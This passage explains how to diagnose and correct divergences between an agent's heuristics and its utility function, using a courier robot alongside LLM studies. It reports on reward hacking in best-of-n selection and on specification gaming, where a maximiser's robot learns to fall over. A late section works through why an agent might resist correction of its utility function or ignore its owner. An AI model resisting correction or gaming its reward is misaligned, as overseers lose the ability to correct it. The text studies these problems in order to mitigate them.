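Researchers have also tried to recover utility functions from choices, most prominently in large language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and co-authors, reports that such models have coherent value systems that emerged without anyone designing them. The method repeatedly asks a model which of two outcomes it prefers. It then fits a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. In the standard form of this model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability of choosing outcome *i* over outcome *j* is

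$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ measures how much it fluctuates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fit is usually good. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven language models and four kinds of outcome, such as government policies and saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used for fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. This shows that the answers are consistent with one another. But the choices used for testing had the same format as those used for fitting, so asking in a different way might still produce different utilities.

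Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which outcome each entry was written for.

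The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice the difference. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Explicit appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
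| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort helped in 25. The models can evidently improve their work, but the utilities that predict their answers in one setting do not motivate them in another.

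A model might also ignore the promise because it doesn't believe that a sponsor exists. The results for harmful outcomes are some evidence against this explanation, since the same kind of promise made the models' work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because training had probably taught the models to avoid them, so the models may have reacted to the topic without evaluating the consequence. The preferences may also affect only some kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

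A fitted utility function summarizes a model's choices, but a model can choose consistently without storing or using such a function. *Utility Engineering* also looks for representations of the utilities inside the models, but a network can represent a quantity without acting on it, as the lost chess puzzles show. A better test for a separate utility function would be to alter the representation of one outcome's value. If the model has such a function, its choices should change in every task where they affect that outcome, while its predictions about the world stay the same. The courier passes this test because its owner can change −20 to 5 without touching the rest of the program.

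## Correcting a divergence

When the courier robot's heuristic and its utility function rank the corridors differently, the owner has to find out which to trust. The obvious repair, retraining the heuristic, is sometimes wrong because the disagreement may come from a false belief or from a utility function that omits something the heuristic captured.

### Which part to correct

After a "wet" reading in the original building, the heuristic ranks the short corridor first, but search scores the short corridor at −3.5 and the long one at 8. Suppose the owner inspects the floor after 100 such readings and finds it wet about 90 times, and the delivery records confirm that wet floors ruin half the parcels. Then the numbers used in the search are sound, and the heuristic is wrong.

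Now suppose the robot moves to a building where only 1% of floors are wet, but perception still uses a prior of 50%. After a "wet" reading, search again scores the short corridor at −3.5. The owner finds that only about 8 of every 100 "wet" readings come from wet floors, which makes the short corridor worth 8.75. The heuristic ranks the corridors correctly, and the belief needs correcting. If the owner retrained the heuristic to match search, the robot would lose an average of 0.75 after each "wet" reading.

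In another office, the robot learned its heuristic by imitating human couriers, who avoid the short corridor when there is a meeting in the room beside it. The utility function scores only parcels. On a dry day, search scores the short corridor 8.5 and the long one 8, but the heuristic ranks the long one higher during meetings. The robot's beliefs and predictions are accurate, but the utility function is wrong because the owner would rather have a late parcel than a disturbed meeting. Only the heuristic reflects that preference, because nobody wrote it down.

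These cases suggest that the owner should first compare the robot's beliefs and predictions with what happened, because every expected utility depends on them. The owner should then run a longer search, in case the first one stopped too early. If the disagreement remains, the owner can judge the outcomes by asking "Is a late parcel better than a disturbed meeting?" rather than "Which corridor is better?", because the answer to the second question also depends on the owner's guesses about wet floors.

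### The written utility function as evidence

An owner who remembers the meetings can add a term for them to the utility function. Omissions that nobody has noticed are harder to correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that an agent treat the utility function its designer wrote as evidence about the intended one. This evidence is valid only for the situations the designer had in mind.

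They assume that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If *ũ* is the written function, *u*\* the intended one and *M̃* the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde u \mid u^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[u^* \mid \tilde u, \tilde M\right]\right).$$

The expectation is the average intended utility of an agent that pursues *ũ* in *M̃*, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing *ũ*. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *u*\*.

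Suppose the owner tested the courier only in the original building, and the robot initially considers −20 and 5 equally likely as the intended value of a damaged parcel. It could follow four rules there:

| Rule | Average if damage is worth −20 | Average if damage is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensor | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| Always short | 2.50 | 8.75 |
| Always long | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Do the opposite of what the sensor suggests | 2.25 | 7.88 |

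The owner wrote −20, which makes the robot follow the sensor. Suppose β is 1 and the owner chose among four functions, each leading to a different rule. An owner who meant −20 would choose this function with a probability of 56%, and an owner who meant 5 would choose it with a probability of 37%, so the robot should be only 60% sure that the owner meant −20. Following the sensor is best under both values, so its success in this building is weak evidence of which one the owner meant.

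The written function gives no evidence about the intended value of things that the training environment lacks. Suppose the robot moves to a hospital, where the short corridor passes a ward. The written function gives 0 for waking a patient, but the office had no patients, so any other number would have produced the same behaviour there. If the robot assigns an 80% probability to an intended value of 0 and 20% to −6, the short corridor on a dry floor is worth 8.8 on average, which is still more than 8.

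Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore had their agent choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the plausible utility functions. By that standard the short corridor is worth 4, so the robot goes round. The worst case depends on where each utility function's zero point is set, which is arbitrary, so the researchers had to measure every plan against a common reference. Average behaviour in the training environment worked best as that reference.

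"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward function for maps of dirt and grass, and the agent then has to reach its target on maps that are 5% lava. An agent that takes the function literally may drive through the lava, since the function doesn't penalise it. The cautious agent avoided lava more often, even when it had no sensor dedicated to lava and worked from 50 raw measurements. It did worse when a classifier had labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The agent considered only reward functions that were weighted sums of the raw measurements, and these could not easily reproduce behaviour planned from the labels.

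The method also makes an agent avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their agent would steer clear of an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The method has to solve a planning problem for each candidate function, and it cannot be expected to work unless the intended function is close to one of them. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a system that does this by proposing new environments in which the candidate functions would lead to different behaviour. The designer revises the function for each environment. The courier would learn more about the intended function from one question about patients than from another thousand deliveries in the office.

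### Retraining the heuristic on the results of search

If the heuristic is wrong and search gives better answers, the owner can train the heuristic on those answers. AlphaZero's training works this way. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same loop independently of DeepMind and named it expert iteration:

1. The fast policy, or apprentice, acts on its own and produces a set of situations.
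2. Search, the expert, works out what to do in each situation, using the apprentice to decide which options to examine.
3. Training produces a new apprentice that imitates the search results.
4. The new apprentice guides the next round of search, which makes the search stronger too.

"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" tested expert iteration on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A search guided by the trained apprentice network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the original. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

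The apprentice's strength also depends on what it is trained to imitate. Anthony and his co-authors trained one network on the move that search chose and another on the share of simulations that each move received. The networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was stronger by 50 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games against the first. The second network could be less accurate where two moves were almost equally good and more accurate where a mistake was serious. The courier should likewise learn the right response to a "wet" reading first, since an error there loses 11.5 and an error after a "dry" reading loses only 0.5.

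Producing examples by search takes a lot of computation. Search was so much slower than training that Anthony and colleagues spent most of their running time on it. A courier could produce its examples overnight by replaying the day's readings and searching each one without a deadline.

Expert iteration trains the heuristics to copy the results of search, so it suits only the first of the three cases above. In the building with 1% wet floors, it would teach the robot to respond to false alarms, and in the office with the meeting room, it would remove the robot's habit of going round.

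In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tested a single pass of this kind on language models. They trained search programs on four board games, including Connect Four, and turned the search records into written comparisons of possible moves. The language model then answered each position itself, while a frozen copy that could read the comparison supplied the target for each token. As a control, they trained the same models on the moves of a simple rule-based player that did no search. They tested the models on board games absent from the training and on six sets of mathematics problems.

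| Model | Games won: before / rule-based teacher / search teacher | Mathematics score: before / rule-based teacher / search teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% / 35% / 45% | 24.1 / 33.9 / 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 45% / 45% / 55% | 48.3 / 51.0 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 53.7% / 55.8% / 62.7% | 74.9 / 74.9 / 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% / 50% / 50% | 19.5 / 19.3 / 19.2 |

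Search records helped the smallest model most, but the rule-based teacher produced two thirds of that model's gain in games and over three quarters of its gain in mathematics. Most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each comes from only about 20 games, so a 10-point gap could be luck. Training a model to reproduce the written comparisons directly was riskier. After this training, Qwen3-8B's win rate with reasoning on fell from 53.7% to 16.4%, and its share of legal moves fell from 100% to 30.6%.

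### Shrinking noisy estimates

Sometimes the heuristic has no particular mistake to unlearn, but its estimates are noisy, and picking the highest one leads to disappointment (the optimizer's curse). The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average in proportion to its noise. If true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of τ², and an estimate *x* has normally distributed noise with variance σ², the best guess at the true value is

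$$\hat v = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, x.$$

With τ² = 1, an estimate of 3 with a noise variance of 3 becomes 0.75, and an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 1 becomes 1.0, so their ranking reverses. If both had the same noise variance, the formula would multiply them by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

Shrinkage can still change a decision when the estimates are equally noisy, if another alternative has a known value. With shrinkage, the courier would not have given up a familiar route for the one that looked best among 100 new ones.

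The calculation takes almost no time, but the owner needs records of past estimates and results to know how noisy each kind of estimate is. The formula also relies on the noise being normally distributed. When 1% of estimates had errors ten times as large as the rest, an estimate of 8 implied a true value below 0.1, but applying the formula with the typical noise would only halve the estimate to 4. Shrinkage also does not correct a heuristic that makes the same mistake every time.

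### Penalising unfamiliar options

Very large errors are most likely where the heuristic has had little training. A designer can therefore subtract a penalty from the score of each option that grows with its uncertainty *u*(*a*):

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat r(a) - \lambda\, u(a).$$

Suppose the courier scores a newly opened passage at 9.5 with an uncertainty of 3, and its usual route at 8 with an uncertainty of 0.2. If λ is 1, the pessimistic scores are 6.5 for the passage and 7.8 for the usual route, so the courier takes the usual route. Pessimism can only lower an estimate, whereas shrinkage would raise an unreliable estimate that was below average.

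*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies such a penalty to best-of-*n* selection among a language model's answers, because the reward model that scores the answers approximates the true goal only on typical answers. The experiments compare selection by the reward model, by the penalty and by both on mathematics and general reasoning problems.

Pessimism, meaning a penalty for uncertainty, makes an agent less likely to explore. In Sutton's maze, by contrast, the only learner to find the new shortcut received a bonus for trying neglected actions. If a courier robot never enters the new passage, it won't learn whether the passage is safe. The owner can reduce this conflict between caution and exploration by having the robot explore without a parcel and applying the penalty only when it carries one.

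The penalty also needs a measure of uncertainty that rises when the heuristic is wrong. KataGo, the Go program that lost in deliberately constructed positions, rated doomed groups of stones as safe with high confidence. If the measure of uncertainty fails in the same cases as the heuristic, the penalty will be small when the heuristic misleads the robot.

### Limiting how strongly the agent optimises

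The remedies so far adjust the scores. An agent can also leave them alone and rely on them less. In soft best-of-*n* selection, it picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(β × score) instead of always taking the highest. With β = 1, a courier comparing 8.5 with 8 would take the higher-scoring corridor 62% of the time, but it would almost never choose −3.5 over 8. A larger β makes selection stricter. (This β is unrelated to the one that measures a designer's skill.)

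*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which the score used for selection was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Soft selection with the best setting still gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-*n*, once *n* reached about 50. Finding that setting in practice requires some knowledge of the true reward.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the method on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of their tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. With 75 candidates per choice, the better settings performed about 8–9 percentage points above this baseline, but very soft selection, with β at 0.5, lost most of the gain. No setting was best on both measures for every type of error,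 and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

Unlike the two experiments, an agent called a quantilizer offers a guarantee. Jessica Taylor designed it while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the routes human couriers take. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random.

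Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer, and *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 a cost that the utility function omits. The guarantee takes three steps:

1. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q* under *D*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by *q*, and it gives the discarded actions a probability of 0.
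2. Hence *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action.
3. Multiplying by the cost and adding over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected damage is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted behaviour, even if it is of a kind nobody has thought of. Suppose one in 1,000 of the routes people take does 1,000 units of hidden damage, an average of 1 unit per trip. Choosing at random from the top 10% of routes can raise that average to at most 10, while a maximiser might take the damaging route every time and do 1,000 units per trip.

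The same reasoning applies to best-of-*n* selection from a trusted distribution *D*. An action *a* can be selected only if it is among the *n* samples, which has a probability of at most *n* × *D*(*a*), so selection multiplies the expected harm by at most *n*, however harm is measured.

A smaller *q* increases both the score and the possible harm. The next table assumes that the scores of human routes follow a standard normal distribution and that their hidden costs average 0.05.

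| Fraction *q* | Average score | Highest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate people) | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If people already take terrible risks once in a thousand trips, a tenfold increase may be unacceptable. The quantilizer also won't use a clever new route that people never take. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

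Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated decisions. If the courier chooses each of ten steps from the top 10%, a particular sequence can become 10^10 times as likely as under human control. This matters if the harm comes from the combination of steps, such as blocking every exit in turn. If each step does separate harm, the total rises at most tenfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as an unknown penalty in the reward.

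Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens if the utility function also omits benefits. Suppose half the human routes have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. These hidden effects average 0, but choosing from the top half could select only the costly routes. Carey proved that the method still has a useful guarantee if the hidden benefits are limited, but not if hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited.

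He then compared quantilizers with maximisers and imitators in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser learned to fall over. Quantilizers had higher true scores than maximisers in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, which imitated the top 1% of demonstrations in the robot task, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Training a quantilizer well is still difficult, and a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem.

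### Learning ends and means separately

If a robot waits in doorways because it is rewarded for a step towards the goal as if that step were the goal, limiting optimisation does little to help. The owner could remove the reward for doorways, but the robot may then find another intermediate step to repeat. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients first resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A system rewarded for each short success might keep prescribing one-minute exercises and never cure anyone. If the provider corrected the reward, the system might settle on a different step.

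A more general remedy is to model people's choices with separate terms for ends and means. Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 that a person judges a clip *h* of an agent's behaviour by

$$G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T),$$

the rewards during the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends. The person prefers clip *h* to clip *h*′ with probability σ(*G*(*h*) − *G*(*h*′)), where σ is the logistic function. A learning algorithm can then fit *r* and *V* as two functions, and the robot pursues only *r*.

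Rewards are easier to tell apart from *V* when both clips end in the same state, because the *V* terms cancel and only the rewards remain. Suppose two clips of the courier end with the same handover. In the first, it spends five steps in the doorway and one in the mail room. In the second, it spends one step in the doorway and five in the mail room. The first clip earns −5 and the second −1, so the owner prefers the second with probability σ(4), or 98%. This preference shows that the owner dislikes waiting in doorways, whereas a clip that merely ended in one would have looked attractive.

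Separating the terms also lets the robot discard people's mistaken beliefs about means. An owner may value the short corridor without knowing that its floor is often wet, and the robot can replace the owner's estimate of the corridor with its own. But the method needs more informative comparisons and a correct choice model. Marklund and his co-authors suspect that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example even slight conflation trapped the agent.

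### Whether people should be able to revise the utility function

If the utility function is fixed, errors in the heuristics or the training data cannot change the agent's goal. But the owner's mistakes in defining that goal also remain, and several of the remedies above require someone to rewrite the function.

An agent may have a reason to resist correction. When there is a 30% chance of a wet floor, the courier that stores −2 for a damaged parcel instead of −20 scores the short corridor at 8.2 and the long one at 8. After a correction it would take the long corridor, a loss of 0.2 by its present utility function. An agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals, like the "realistic" agent described earlier, would prevent the correction if it knew how to and if preventing it lost less than 0.2. It would do this even if it didn't value its own survival or dislike its owner.

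Treating the written function as evidence removes this reason. Suppose the robot considers −2 and −20 equally likely. Without a correction, it would take the long corridor for 8, because the short one is worth 6.85 on average. If the owner will reveal the right number first, the robot can take the short corridor for 8.2 if the number is −2 and the long one for 8 if it is −20, an average of 8.1. The correction gives the robot useful information, so allowing it raises the expected value by 0.1.

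The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it were 99% sure of −2, an infallible correction would gain it only 0.025. It would then do better to ignore its owner if it thought the owner got the number wrong more than about 11% of the time. The robot might also be certain of the wrong function because the right one was never among its candidates. Uncertainty about the goal therefore makes an agent more willing to accept correction but doesn't guarantee that it will.

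One sensible arrangement is to let the owner revise the utility function but prevent training, the heuristics and the robot itself from changing it. The robot should also not gain by persuading its owner to write an easier function, so it should judge such persuasion by the function it had beforehand. After each revision, the owner can rerun a stored set of past decisions to see which ones change. This would catch a misplaced minus sign before the robot ruined any parcels.

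### Faults, signs and remedies

Several faults can occur at once, and fixing one may hide another. The table therefore starts with beliefs and predictions, which the owner should correct before retraining anything on the results of search.

| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | Wet floors are much rarer or more common than the robot's probabilities imply | Correct the assumed frequencies or the sensor; leave the heuristic alone |
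| Wrong world model | The beliefs are accurate, but actions have different results from those predicted | Retrain the model on observed results |
| Wrong heuristic | A longer search with accurate beliefs reverses the ranking, and the results bear it out | Expert iteration |
| Omission in the utility function | Beliefs and predictions are accurate, but the owner prefers the outcome of the heuristic's choice | Revise the function; until then, treat it as evidence valid only for familiar situations |
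| Noisy estimates | Chosen options disappoint on average, especially those with the least reliable estimates | Shrink each estimate in proportion to its noise |
| Overrated unfamiliar options | The worst disappointments come from options unlike those in training | Penalise uncertainty; explore when mistakes do little harm |
| Hidden costs that nobody can list | Scores rise with more search while people's spot checks get worse | Quantilizer, or selection from fewer candidates |
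| Means rewarded as ends | The robot lingers at or repeats an intermediate step | Learn rewards and values separately |
| Habit that ignores the goal | The robot's choice stays the same after the owner changes the value of its outcome | Make the robot search before such choices, then retrain the habit on the results |
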